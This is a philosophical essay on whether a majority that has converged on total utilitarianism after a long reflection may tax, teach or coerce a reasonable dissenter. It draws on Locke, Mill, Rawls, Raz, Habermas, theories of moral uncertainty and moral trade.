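If Harman is right, Nora's careful reflection is no excuse. According to the true theory, the happiness of people who might exist matters a great deal, and Nora is not moved by it. Harman would have grounds for saying that she, like Max, does not care enough about something important.

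This seems much harsher than the verdict on Max. The men he kills are in front of him, pleading with him, and he needs no theory to see why he should stop. Nora cannot accept a claim that people reached only after ten thousand years of argument, and that decent people rejected for most of that time. If she is to blame for not caring enough, so were nearly all of them. Harman's account is convincing where anyone who cared about other people would notice that something was wrong, but it is not clear that they would all notice something wrong with failing to create someone. A follower of Harman could answer that total utilitarians do notice it. But they noticed it with the help of arguments that did not convince Nora, who also cares about people.

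### Theories that people should not believe

So far we have assumed that the people who accept the theory would want Nora to believe it. But the theory itself might imply that she shouldn't, because beliefs can affect welfare, just as actions can. Suppose a thousand people who believe in common-sense morality have 100 units of welfare each. If they all became utilitarians, they might begin to break promises whenever they calculated that it would do more good. They would often calculate wrongly, usually in their own favour, and they would trust each other less. If each of them ended up with 90 units, their belief in utilitarianism would have reduced total welfare by 10,000 units, and by utilitarian standards it would have been better for them not to believe it.

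Sidgwick saw this possibility in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought that a utilitarian might have to hope that most people reject utilitarianism, and that it could sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. He added that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly secret too.

Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it implies that people ought to make themselves believe some other theory. He distinguished this from a less drastic possibility, that people would do more good if they did not always try to do the most good. His example is Clare, who loves her child so much that she would save him instead of several strangers. A utilitarian can say that Clare would be wrong to do this, but that it is best for parents to love their children as she does, because a world without such love would be much worse. Clare could believe all this herself, whereas people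 do best by the standards of a self-effacing theory only if they think it is false.

Parfit thought a theory could be true even if it implied that people should try not to believe it, though most people's first reaction is that something must be wrong with such a theory. He imagined that Satan rules the universe and knows which theory is true. Satan cannot make that theory false, but he can make sure that anyone who believes it will suffer for it. The theory would then imply that people should try not to believe it, but it would still be true, because its truth doesn't depend on what happens to people who believe it.

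Some philosophers disagree about moral theories in particular. Rawls thought that principles of justice had to be ones that everyone could publicly accept, and many Kantians say something similar about morality in general. Williams mocked the alternative as "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors, because it suggests a few administrators who know the truth and keep it from the population. If these philosophers are right, a self-effacing theory cannot be correct, but it does not follow that everyone has to believe the correct theory. A theory that everyone could publicly accept might still fail to convince some people, and Rawls's requirement does not oblige them to change their minds.

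Getting from "this theory is true" to "everyone must accept it" therefore requires a further premise about why acceptance matters. If the premise is that people should believe what their evidence supports, it applies only to people whose evidence supports the theory, and Nora may not be one of them. If the premise is that acceptance would do good, a utilitarian has to find out whether that is true. If it isn't, the people who spent ten thousand years discovering the theory would have to consider keeping it secret. And if Nora had decided to pay her tenth as a precaution, she might already be doing everything the theory requires of her without believing it.

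## Whether a society could require people to accept it

Suppose Nora does not take that precaution. She keeps her tenth, says publicly that the theory is false, and raises her daughter to agree. The majority could respond by making disbelief a crime, by taking the money from her wages, or by having schools teach her daughter that the theory is true. A government might have the right to do one of these without having the right to do the others. Most countries make pacifists pay taxes that buy weapons, but few punish people for being pacifists. Many also teach children that humans evolved from other animals and leave their parents free to deny it.

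### Locke and Proast on forcing people to believe

European governments spent centuries trying to make their subjects hold the right religious beliefs. In 1689 the English philosopher John Locke, in *Letter Concerning Toleration*, gave three reasons why this was none of their business:

- Nobody has given rulers authority over belief. There is no sign that God has, and the people could not have done so, because no one can believe whatever somebody else tells him to, even if he tries.
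- Rulers work through penalties, and penalties cannot change what a person takes to be true. Prison may get a man to church, but only evidence can make him believe what he hears there. A ruler may of course argue with him, as anyone may.
- Even if penalties could change minds, they would mostly change them for the worse. The world's princes disagreed about religion, and at most one religion was true. If every prince imposed his own, whether people were saved would depend on where they were born.

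Jonas Proast, an Oxford chaplain, replied the next year in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd*. He accepted that force cannot replace reasons, but he thought it could make people consider reasons they would otherwise ignore. He observed that most people get their religion from their upbringing or from someone they admire. They grow fond of it because it is theirs, study only the arguments on their own side, and get angry with anyone who suggests looking at the other. If gentle persuasion fails, modest penalties might make them wonder whether their religion is worth the trouble, and so lead them to examine it. Force would then help the truth "indirectly and at a distance". Jolley (2017), in *Why Shouldn't We Compel Them to Come In?*, compares this with Pascal's advice to unbelievers, since a fine for missing church would at least get people to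 hear the sermon. Proast opposed burning, maiming and starving dissenters, partly because such cruelty makes people hate the religion it is used to promote.

Locke's second reason does not answer this. A student who fears failing an exam may read a book she would never have opened otherwise and come to agree with it. Her belief is no less sincere than if she had chosen to read the book without that fear.

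Proast admitted that force would be unnecessary if everyone looked for the truth carefully and without prejudice. By that standard he would have no case against Nora, who has done this. But he also thought that anyone who looks for the true religion properly will find it, and he took the variety of religions as proof that many people had not looked properly. A majority that reasoned this way would treat Nora's disbelief as evidence that she needed more penalties, and only her agreement would convince them otherwise. Locke replied within three months, in *A Second Letter Concerning Toleration*, and continued to reply for years. One of his objections was that a law against dissenters punishes people who have thought hard about religion and spares those who attend the official church without having thought about it at all.

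In the best-known modern assessment of Locke's argument, *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, Waldron (1988) largely sides with Proast and calls the argument "inadequate and unconvincing". Governments cannot change beliefs directly, but they can influence them by controlling which books people read and which preachers they hear. Waldron also objects that Locke argues that persecution is futile, when he should have argued that it wrongs its victims. Locke's argument therefore gives persecutors no reason to stop if they find a method that works.

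Other scholars think this misreads Locke. Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, rejects the charge that Locke identified with the persecutors' interests. According to *Locke and the politics and theology of toleration*, the claim that force is ineffective plays only a supporting role in Locke's theory. Tate also notes that Locke gave up that claim during his quarrel with Proast and still had other arguments for toleration.

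A successful long reflection might undermine two of Locke's arguments. People who had learned to alter their minds might be able to make Nora believe the theory overnight, so force would no longer be useless. And if every government accepted the same true theory, it would no longer be the case that most rulers would impose a false one. That leaves Locke's claim that nobody has given rulers the authority to impose beliefs. He defended it partly by saying that people cannot believe on command, so it would need a new defence. One possible defence is that a belief put into Nora's head would not be her judgement about anything, since she would have it whether or not the arguments were good. Imposing belief this way would also be dangerous in practice, because if the theory contained a mistake, the people given the belief would be the least likely to notice it.

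### Mill on challenging a true opinion

John Stuart Mill made this danger central to *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people should be free to attack even a true opinion, partly because they have no other way to know that it is true. He said that if nobody had been allowed to question Newton's physics, people could not have been as sure of it as they were. People did keep questioning it, and Einstein later replaced it. Mill also thought that people who never hear an opinion challenged forget the grounds for it and eventually forget what it means. His example was Christians who say that the poor are blessed but don't act on that belief.

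The first reason still applies after ten thousand years of challenges, because the value of further challenges depends on how long people expect to rely on the answer. Suppose that in a hundred centuries nobody has found a serious mistake in the theory, and that at the start people had no idea how likely a century's work was to find one. Laplace's rule of succession then gives the chance that nobody will find one in the next *N* centuries as 101/(101 + *N*). This is about 99 percent for the next century, but only about 50 percent for the next hundred centuries. The rule is crude, and someone who had good reason to trust the theory from the start could be more confident. But people who are about to commit a galaxy to the theory for millions of years have to care about more than the next century. The calculation also assumes that critics were free to look for mistakes throughout, since the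 lack of known mistakes would not be evidence for the theory if the police had arrested anyone who found one.

Mill expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as people learned more. He welcomed this on the whole, but wanted teachers to find some substitute for real opponents, as Socrates had done by cross-examining people who thought they understood a subject. The Catholic Church used to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against making someone a saint, and after a long reflection people could similarly train advocates for every theory they had rejected. Mill doubted that appointed advocates were as good as real opponents, though, because he thought people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them. If nearly everyone has become a total utilitarian, few people still believe the rejected theories, so the majority should be glad to have Nora as a sincere opponent.

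This is a reason to let her speak but not to let her keep the money, since she can argue against the theory just as well after the government has taken her tenth.

### Rawls on why free people go on disagreeing

Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that many people who remain unconvinced are neither careless nor selfish, which weakens one reason a government might give for overruling them. He called the ordinary causes of disagreement among reasonable people the burdens of judgement. The evidence on hard questions is complicated and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter can still weigh them differently, partly because their lives have been different. Moral concepts are vague, so people have to interpret them. There are often moral considerations on both sides, and no society has room for every value, so people have to choose between them.

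Rawls concluded that free people would never agree for long on one comprehensive doctrine, meaning a view about what is valuable in life as a whole, such as Catholicism or utilitarianism. He thought a society could stay united behind such a doctrine only if the state used its power oppressively, as the Inquisition did in the Middle Ages. He thought this was also true of secular doctrines, including utilitarianism and Kant's moral philosophy.

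Rawls's view contradicts MacAskill's hope that people with enough time would converge on the same moral theory. If the whole world had agreed on total utilitarianism for ten generations, MacAskill would count that as evidence for the theory, while Rawls would ask whether the state had used force to maintain the agreement.

Rawls based his prediction on a few centuries of European history and on the limits of ordinary people. A long reflection would change some of the conditions he took for granted. More time would help people work through complicated evidence and let them make vague concepts more precise, although they might disagree about how to do so. It is hard to see why more time would make them weigh considerations alike. If they had spread to other planets, their lives might also differ far more than they do now.

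Even very good arguments would have to persuade each new generation again. Suppose 95 percent of believers' children and 20 percent of unbelievers' children come to accept the theory. The share of unbelievers would then settle at a fifth of the population, because at that point as many children of believers reject the theory as children of unbelievers accept it. In a population of ten billion, two billion would remain unconvinced. To reduce that number, the majority would have to improve the arguments or start pressuring families.

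But free people do agree about some difficult things. Physicists accept quantum mechanics without being forced to, and most people today would still condemn slavery if no law prohibited it. Rawls himself treated the wrongness of slavery as a fixed point that any account of justice has to respect. His prediction concerns whole views of life, which involve much more than a single judgement and cannot be settled by experiment. If it is correct, it would be a serious problem for anyone who wants the reflection to end in one theory that everybody accepts, and a smaller one for anyone who hopes for agreement on a few large decisions.

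### Whether being right is enough

Rawls thought that on the most basic political questions, a government should rely only on principles that all reasonable citizens could be expected to endorse. He recommended his own principles of justice because he thought they met this standard, and he did not claim that they were true.

The philosopher Joseph Raz objected in 1990 that this is impossible. Recommending a theory of justice means recommending it as true, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to follow it. If Rawls thinks that governments should care about stable agreement among citizens, he is relying on a claim about what matters, which he must think is true. Raz saw no reason why a state should act on that truth and ignore others that it knows. If total utilitarianism is true and the government knows it, then leaving Nora alone out of respect for her mistaken opinion sacrifices an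 enormous amount of good.

Raz thought governments should use force sparingly, even to make people do what is right, because a good life has to be largely one's own. On his account, one person normally has authority over another if the other would better follow the reasons that really apply to her by obeying than by judging for herself. If the moral theory is true, Nora would do better by obeying. But Raz made an exception for matters, such as whom to marry, where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Nora might say that what she owes to people who do not exist is one of those matters, though this would be harder to defend for a tax than for a marriage.

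A government can also accept Raz's point and still decline to impose a policy. Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, distinguishes the policy that is ideally best from the one that is best all things considered. Someone may think that a policy would be best if everyone agreed to it, but not if adopting it meant imposing it on people against their will. A government has to take that unwillingness into account when it decides which policy is best all things considered.

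In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a society should do, but denies that being right gives them authority. A doctor who knows exactly what her patient should eat still has no right to lock his fridge. Estlund thinks authority needs a further justification that is acceptable to every qualified point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are. Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes. Estlund replies that the educated might share a bias that cancels out the benefit of their education, and that a person could reasonably suspect this without being able to say what the bias was. People asked to accept the conclusions of a long reflection could suspect the same of those who had the leisure to take part in it.

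A follower of Raz will say that Estlund's requirement is one more controversial claim about what is true. Estlund agrees, and does not count people who reject the requirement as qualified. He also allows that people can be under an authority they have not accepted. In his example, a flight attendant tells a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. The passenger refuses to take orders from her, but Estlund thinks she has authority over him anyway, because it is wrong of him to refuse. The majority could compare Nora to this passenger, but the comparison works only if people who never come into existence are like the injured, and Nora denies that they are.

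The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected by it could agree to it in a free discussion, one in which nobody is left out, anyone can question anything, and only the better argument persuades people. Because the principle concerns what people *could* accept, one person's refusal does not necessarily make a norm invalid. If Nora refuses because she is stubborn or has misunderstood something, the norm may still be valid. But if the discussion was fair and she has still not heard an argument that answers her objection, the others cannot yet claim to know that the norm is valid. They also cannot settle the matter by working out on her behalf what she would say, because Habermas insists on real conversations.

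The principle also does not make clear who should be included in the discussion. The happy people whom the tax would pay to create cannot take part, and Nora and the majority disagree about whether failing to create them would affect anyone.

Habermas does not require unanimity, since a society that waited for it could pass hardly any laws. He regards a majority vote as a pause in a continuing discussion. The minority can accept the result for now because it can still try to win the others over. He adds that laws require only compliance, and people may comply for any reason, including fear of a fine. On this view, the majority could tax Nora after a fair debate, provided that she could keep trying to get the tax repealed, but it could not pass a law that could never be repealed. A tax to pay for a fleet that leaves at nearly the speed of light comes close to such a law, because repealing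 the tax would not bring the ships back.

### Laws that some reasonable people reject

Many political philosophers now build on Rawls by defending a principle of public justification, which forbids governments from enforcing a law unless they can justify it to every reasonable person. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt 2024) describes two ways the principle can go wrong. If nearly everyone counts as reasonable and anyone can block a law she thinks second-best, there will be no laws. If only those who accept the correct moral theory count as reasonable, the principle allows whatever that theory allows, and so no longer differs from Raz's view. To avoid the first problem, many defenders of the principle say that a law is justified to someone as long as she has reason to think it better than having no law on the subject. On these terms Nora can accept many imperfect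 laws, but she would still reject the tax because she thinks having no such tax would be better.

People also disagree about whether a law passes the test. Billingham, in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, imagines a law that makes drivers buy a device to clean their exhaust fumes. Becky thinks every citizen's own values support the law, once we correct obvious mistakes and supply information that is easy to get. Colin thinks she is supplying too much information. He says the scientific evidence is disputed, and some people who reasoned well would still conclude that the device isn't worth the money. If Becky's side enforces the law anyway, they seem to be imposing their own view on Colin, which the principle was supposed to prevent. But if they have to wait until nobody thinks a law fails the test, they will never be able to enforce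 one.

Billingham thinks they may enforce it if Becky is right. The principle requires respect for people's values and for the reasons those values give them, but not for their opinions about when laws are legitimate. He compares it with the view that a law is legitimate if everyone has consented to it. On that view, a law that everyone had consented to would still be legitimate even if one of them did not believe in consent theory.

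His last character, Denise, resembles the majority in Nora's world. She thinks that anyone who reasoned properly would become a Christian, so a law enforcing Christian morality is already justified to everybody. Billingham answers that she expects too much of people. The test is what they would accept after a respectable amount of good reasoning, and many would still not accept Christianity. This holds even if Christianity is true and everyone would believe it if they were fully informed and perfectly rational. If he is right, a government could know that ideal reflection leads everyone to total utilitarianism and still have no right to impose it on people as they are.

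The majority might reply that ten thousand years of work has changed what counts as a respectable amount of reasoning, much as a schoolchild can now follow proofs that were once beyond the best mathematicians. That could be a fair reply to someone who refused to read the arguments, but Nora has read them all.

Billingham admits that his view now has the same structure as the one it opposes. Raz wants the state to act on the true theory of morality, and Billingham wants it to act on the true theory of legitimacy, even if people disagree. This doesn't refute Billingham, but it means that people who appeal to public justification still have to argue about what is true, because the principle of public justification must itself be true.

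Barrett and Schmidt try to do without that assumption. They ask what a government should do if it is unsure about morality, including whether the principle of public justification is correct. Like MacAskill, they say it should weigh each moral view by its probability. A law that reasonable people reject has some chance of being wrong, because the people we call reasonable are usually people who might be right. According to many moral theories, wrongful coercion is also worse than a wrongful failure to coerce, and no plausible theory implies the opposite. So an uncertain government should normally be reluctant to enforce such laws. If its confidence is split equally between a view on which a law would be great and one on which it would be disastrous, it should prefer a law that is tolerable on both views.

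Barrett and Schmidt also find a systematic exception when the stakes are very high. Someone who thinks factory farming has only a 5 percent chance of being wrong should still regard it as a disaster in expectation, because it kills more than 100 billion animals a year. They say the same about laws that affect people in the far future. Suppose a government is 60 percent confident in the theory behind the tax. If the theory is true, the tax does 10 units of good, and if it is false, the tax does 20 units of wrong. The expected result is 6 − 8 = −2, so the government should not tax Nora. But if the tax would do 1,000 units of good, even 3 percent confidence would justify it.

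Barrett and Schmidt accept that people like Nora can be reasonable, and they count the view that we have no obligations to far-future people as a reasonable one. They conclude that governments should give public justification a great deal of weight but may override it when the moral stakes are high. It should get more weight the more people object and the more strongly they object, so a lone objector counts for rather little.

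This seems sensible for a government deciding on a meat tax, but it offers Nora almost no protection. Every decision about settling a galaxy has enormous stakes, so the exception would cover nearly all the decisions that a long reflection is for. But the exception doesn't automatically favour the majority. If the government also gives some weight to the view that a civilisation of that size would contain terrible suffering, the stakes are just as high on the other side, and the result depends on how the government divides its confidence between the two views.

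### Teaching the theory in schools

Taxing Nora does not change her opinions, but lessons could change her daughter's. Children have to learn some morality before they can judge it, so schools cannot wait for their consent. *The problem of rational moral enlistment* (Tillson, 2017) discusses a proposal by the philosopher of education Michael Hand about what schools may teach as true. Hand thinks teachers may try to make pupils believe something only if, given the evidence, it would be contrary to reason to disbelieve it or suspend judgement, and only by rational means. They may, for example, teach as true that smoking causes cancer. On open questions, they should explain the different views without promoting any of them.

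Hand argues that some moral standards pass this test. People who live together all want to avoid fights and breakdowns of cooperation, and if everyone did as they liked, even the strong would mostly have a miserable time. So everyone has a reason to support rules against killing and stealing, and children can follow that reason. Schools may therefore teach these rules as justified, and they should teach children why.

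John White objects that this gives a child no reason not to steal when nobody will find out. He would simply bring children up to care about other people. Tillson agrees with the objection and adds others. It is easier to see that murder is wrong than that it is wrong because it endangers cooperation, and torturing animals is wrong even though it would not make society collapse. But he thinks White gives up too much, because children should learn that they ought to care about others, not merely come to care because their parents happened to. He would instead have teachers lead pupils through reflective equilibrium, starting from the moral judgements the pupils already make.

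Hand's argument for teaching rules against killing and stealing would not extend to total utilitarianism, because people can live together in peace without creating happy strangers around other stars. His test might still allow schools to teach the theory as true if Nora's disbelief is contrary to reason. If she is only weighing the evidence differently, as Rawls thought reasonable people would, schools should teach it as one view among several. Hand accepts that pupils can rationally believe something on an expert's word, so the majority might appeal to experts instead, but they would first have to show that there are experts on this question. Tillson's method might not help the majority either. If the daughter's firmest moral judgements came from her mother, she might examine them very carefully and still agree with her mother.

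Tillson also suggests a middle option. Suppose there is an even chance that people have obligations to future generations, and that acting as if they did would be a much smaller burden than the suffering it might prevent. He thinks teachers could then persuade children to act as if they had these obligations, without trying to convince them that the obligations exist. A school could teach Nora's daughter to pay her tenth as a precaution and let her make up her own mind about the theory.

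He allows that indoctrination might occasionally be a duty, and gives the example of Islamic State fighters. If a security force could make them give up their beliefs by some non-rational means, and so prevent further massacres, he thinks it would be obliged to do so. The majority would be unwise to take this as a precedent, because most people can see what is wrong with a massacre without accepting any particular moral theory, but they would need a theory to see Nora's daughter as a comparable threat.

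Mill distrusted state schools because he thought they would mould people to be exactly alike. He was willing to let the state examine every child, but on disputed questions he wanted the examiners to ask only who holds which opinion, and on what grounds. All children, including Nora's daughter, would then have to learn both Nora's arguments and the majority's. If schools taught the theory as settled instead, nearly everyone might believe it within a few generations, but nobody could tell from that agreement whether the arguments for it were good.

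## What could be settled without agreement on a theory

Nora and the majority disagree about total utilitarianism, but they would all be upset if her daughter stole from a neighbour or tortured a cat. They can sit on the same jury and punish the same crimes. If people can agree on this much while rejecting each other's theories, a long reflection might settle some practical questions without producing a theory that everyone accepts.

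### Shared rules and different reasons

The American philosopher Robert Adams, in *Religious Ethics in a Pluralistic Society*, argues that a society needs a common morality but not a common ethical theory. He was answering critics who thought religious ethical theories would divide people and wanted a secular theory that everyone could accept. A common morality can exist with hardly any theory because, as Adams points out, children learn that kindness is good and stealing is wrong long before they hear of any ethical theory, and most people reach adulthood knowing little about such theories.

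Common morality might still collapse once people had developed moral theories and found that they disagreed. Adams replies that people have already done so and common morality has survived. He thinks this is because they are surer that lying, stealing and killing are generally wrong than they are of any theory. If a theory implied that murder was usually fine, they would reject the theory. Similarly, people knew that a pint of mercury was heavier than a pint of water long before quantum mechanics, and they will still know it if physicists replace quantum mechanics.

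Adams believes that wrongness is the property of being contrary to the commands of a loving God. An atheist can reject this and still agree with him that lying is wrong, just as two people can agree that two and two make four while disagreeing about what numbers are.

Adams says that this agreement has limits. Nearly everyone condemns killing, but people disagree deeply about war, capital punishment and euthanasia. The more people share a common morality, the less it covers. It can also be mistaken, so Adams wants people to listen to reformers who say that everyone has wrongly tolerated slavery or the slaughter of animals. Adams's argument gives good reason to expect agreement on the rules people need in order to live together, such as the rule against hitting, which every child has to learn. It gives much less reason to expect agreement on what to do with a galaxy and the other questions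 that the long reflection is for, since children don't have to decide those.

Rawls hoped for agreement on something more ambitious, the basic principles of justice. In what he called an overlapping consensus, people with different views of life support the same principles, each for their own moral reasons. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she thinks faith has to be free, a Kantian because he values autonomy, and a utilitarian because persecution makes people miserable. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce between parties who cannot defeat each other. Many Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century tolerated each other only on those terms, and either side would have stopped if it had become strong enough. The difference matters for an agreement that has to last thousands of years, because the balance of power is bound to change in that time. But an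 overlapping consensus is possible only if each view already contains a reason to support the same principles, which a truce doesn't require.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks it is often easier to agree about a particular case than about principles. In 1995 he described "incompletely theorised agreements". Three people might agree to protect a rare frog, one because she thinks every species has value in itself, another because its skin might yield a medicine, and the third because God made it. Judges often decide cases this way, and Sunstein thinks it helps the losers accept the result, because nobody has told them that their deepest convictions are false. But the agreement may not extend to the next case. If scientists could store the frog's DNA, the person who wanted the medicine might no longer object to draining the pond.

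### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The best-known historical example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in December 1948. While governments were preparing it, UNESCO asked philosophers and other thinkers from many countries what they thought human rights were based on. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, and had told him they agreed as long as nobody asked them why.

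The drafters had to leave out some of the reasons. Brazil's delegation wanted the first article to say that human beings were created in the image of God. Peng-chun Chang, the Chinese delegate, pointed out that China had its own ideals and traditions and had not asked to include them, and the Brazilians withdrew their proposal. The delegates also cut the words "by nature" from the statement that human beings are endowed with reason and conscience. The final version does not mention who or what endowed them.

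Forty-eight countries voted for the Declaration, eight abstained and none voted against it. The abstainers included Saudi Arabia, which objected to the right to change one's religion, and South Africa, which was beginning to introduce apartheid. Most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote. Avoiding hard cases also helped the delegates agree. They discussed abortion and the death penalty, but the right to life they adopted mentions neither. The Declaration was not legally binding, and the United Nations did not adopt the two treaties that turned most of it into law until 1966.

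People with very different moral theories can agree on an important list of rights, at least just after a terrible war. But many of these rights tell governments what they must not do, and people can obey a ban on torture while living in very different ways. It is harder to see how a similar list could say what anyone should build in another galaxy, since two groups cannot both fill the same galaxy with what they think is best.

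### Acting without knowing which theory is right

A person sometimes has to choose when the moral theories she takes seriously conflict. The simplest method is to follow the theory she thinks most likely to be true, but the result can depend on how she counts theories. Suppose she gives egoism a 10 percent chance and utilitarianism a 90 percent chance, divided equally between ten versions. Each version then has a 9 percent chance, so she would have to follow egoism and act selfishly, although she is 90 percent sure that this is wrong.

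MacAskill and colleagues defend maximising expected choiceworthiness, the method MacAskill described to Wiblin, which adds up an option's scores on all the theories, weighting each score by that theory's probability. Makins illustrates it in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* with a lottery winner who can give her money either to a malaria charity or to her family.

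| Option | Impartial theory (probability 0.4) | Family theory (probability 0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to the charity | 1,000 | 40 | 424 |
| Give to her family | 10 | 60 | 40 |

She thinks the family theory is more likely to be true, but the charity still comes out well ahead because much more is at stake according to the impartial theory.

But the unsolved problem of comparing theories arises here too. Nothing in the family theory determines whether its scores should be 40 and 60 or 2,000 and 3,000, because both pairs rank the options the same way. With the larger numbers, giving to the charity scores 1,600 and giving to her family scores 1,804, so she should help her family after all. She could try to solve this by rescaling each theory so that its best option scores 1 and its worst 0. When there are only two options, however, this makes the more probable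 theory win every time, regardless of the stakes. Some moral views do not provide scores at all. The Ten Commandments forbid both murder and coveting, but they do not specify how much worse one is than the other.

A very improbable theory can also determine how someone should act. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Someone who gave this theory a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true might still have to organise her whole life around not stepping on ants.

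Makins thinks the lottery winner should instead ask how much she would want to help the charity if she supposed that the impartial theory was true. She can compare her answers for different theories because they all measure the strength of her own desires. She need not let a theory about insects dominate her life if she would not care that much about insects even supposing it was true. The drawback is that what she rationally ought to do depends on how much she cares about morality, so somebody who cared very little could rationally keep the money.

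The moral parliament is another way to avoid comparing theories. Bostrom (2009) proposed it as a metaphor that he did not think was exactly correct, and Newberry and Ord developed it. The lottery winner imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, so the impartial theory has 40 and the family theory has 60. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. If they all vote for their favourite options, the impartial delegates expect 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 10 = 406, and the family delegates expect 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52.

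Now suppose someone proposes dividing the money equally. This scores 505 on the impartial theory. It scores 58 on the family theory, because the first half of the money does most to make her relatives secure. Both groups prefer this to the lottery, so all 100 delegates vote for it. Multiplying the family theory's scores by 50 would not change the vote, because each delegate compares options only on his own theory's scale. Maximising expected choiceworthiness with the original scores would still give everything to the charity, because dividing the money has an expected score of only about 237.

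(Newberry and Ord add that the winner should simply choose whichever option gets the most votes. The delegates have to believe in the lottery so that large parties have a reason to bargain with small ones, and since they are imaginary, nobody minds deceiving them.)

One problem with the parliament is that its majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three theories are equally probable. One ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and the third ranks C over A over B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the winner's choice can depend on which pair she is offered. She could avoid this by holding a single vote on all the decisions of her life, but nobody could work out the result.

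These methods would help people who are still unsure after a long reflection, but they do not make people agree with each other. Nora gives total utilitarianism a 20 percent chance of being correct, and most of her neighbours give it far more. Even if they all used the same method perfectly, they could reach opposite conclusions about the tax, and they would have to negotiate to settle it.

### Moral trade

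Delegates in an imaginary parliament can make bargains, and so can real people. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes Victoria, a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul, who eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to the poor. He still thinks that animals don't matter morally, and she still cares about them more than about poverty, but both think the world is better for the deal. A moral trade is an exchange that parties with different moral views each regard as making the world better. (Ord's own definition also covers deals in which one side gains only money or convenience.)

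Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher is about to give the same amount to a campaign for it. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so the two agree to send all $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. In 2012 a website called Repledge tried to arrange such trades between supporters of the two main American political parties, but it closed before anyone could make one. Nora and the majority could make a similar deal by agreeing to give hospitals the money they now spend on campaigns about the tax.

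The gains could be much larger in space. Suppose two groups have to divide ten galaxies. Group C has fairly ordinary values and cares mostly about home, so it values the Milky Way at 95 and the other nine galaxies together at 5. Group T is made up of total utilitarians, who value each galaxy at 10 because they could fill any of them with happy people. If the groups fight for everything and C has a 90 percent chance of winning, fighting has an expected value of 90 for C and 10 for T. If C instead takes the Milky Way and T takes the rest, C gets 95 and T gets 90. Both do better than by fighting, and each gets nearly everything it wants without changing its values.

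C might offer less generous terms. T expects only 10 from a fight, so it would still gain by accepting two galaxies, worth 20. C would then keep the Milky Way and seven others, worth about 98.9 to it. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, accepts that such bargains reflect power rather than fairness, and sees no way to avoid this. A group with no power would have nothing to bargain with, however good its moral view was.

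The gain also depends on the groups valuing the galaxies differently. Suppose C comes to value every galaxy at 10, as T does. C wants to fill them all with temples, while T still wants to fill them with happy people who have no use for temples. If C takes nine galaxies and T takes one, they get 90 and 10, the same as they expected from the fight. Any other division makes one group better off only by making the other worse off. They would still have a good reason not to fight if a war would destroy some of the galaxies or kill people.

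They could recover some of the gain by finding a use that both groups liked. If people could live happily among the temples, so that each group valued a shared galaxy at 8, they could share four galaxies and leave six to C. C would then get 92 and T 32. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build a society that was both blissful and wise. They think such solutions are unlikely when each side wants to use every resource in one very particular way. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. For example, two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

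Some groups would rather gamble for all the resources than divide them. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, so a brain made from ten galaxies would be worth 100 and one made from five would be worth 25. That person would prefer an even chance of getting all ten galaxies, which has an expected value of 50, to a guaranteed five.

### When compromise would produce a good future

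A deal that satisfies everyone who makes it might still produce a bad future, for instance if they all have the wrong values. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would converge on the right moral view, and they think compromise is the most likely route to a mostly great future. In their view, compromise could work even if only a minority, perhaps as small as one in a million, reached the right view and wanted to act on it, provided that this minority could get what it wanted by trading with everyone else.

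They think several things could prevent this. If a few people hold all the power, perhaps none of them will have the right view. If the majority can ban whatever it dislikes, it may ban something that the minority values enormously, even though the majority would lose almost nothing by allowing it. The deal also has to be made while people are still poor enough to give up distant galaxies for comforts at home, because once they have every comfort, they may want the galaxies too.

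The outcome also depends on which moral view is right. If, on the right view, a few galaxies are enough to achieve nearly all the possible value, the minority can probably acquire them. But if value keeps growing in proportion to resources, the minority gets little more than its original share. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic values, such people might make up about one in a hundred of those who always want more resources. If the minority's share of the universe were also about one in a hundred, 99 percent of the possible value would be lost.

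They worry more about threats. Suppose T has its nine galaxies, worth 90, and C can use few resources to create suffering that T counts as −60. If C threatens to do this, T would do better to hand over five galaxies and keep four, worth 40, than to keep all nine and end up with 90 − 60 = 30. T might refuse, so that nobody has a reason to threaten it again, but C might then carry out the threat to show that it was serious. The victims, who had no part in the dispute, would lose most.

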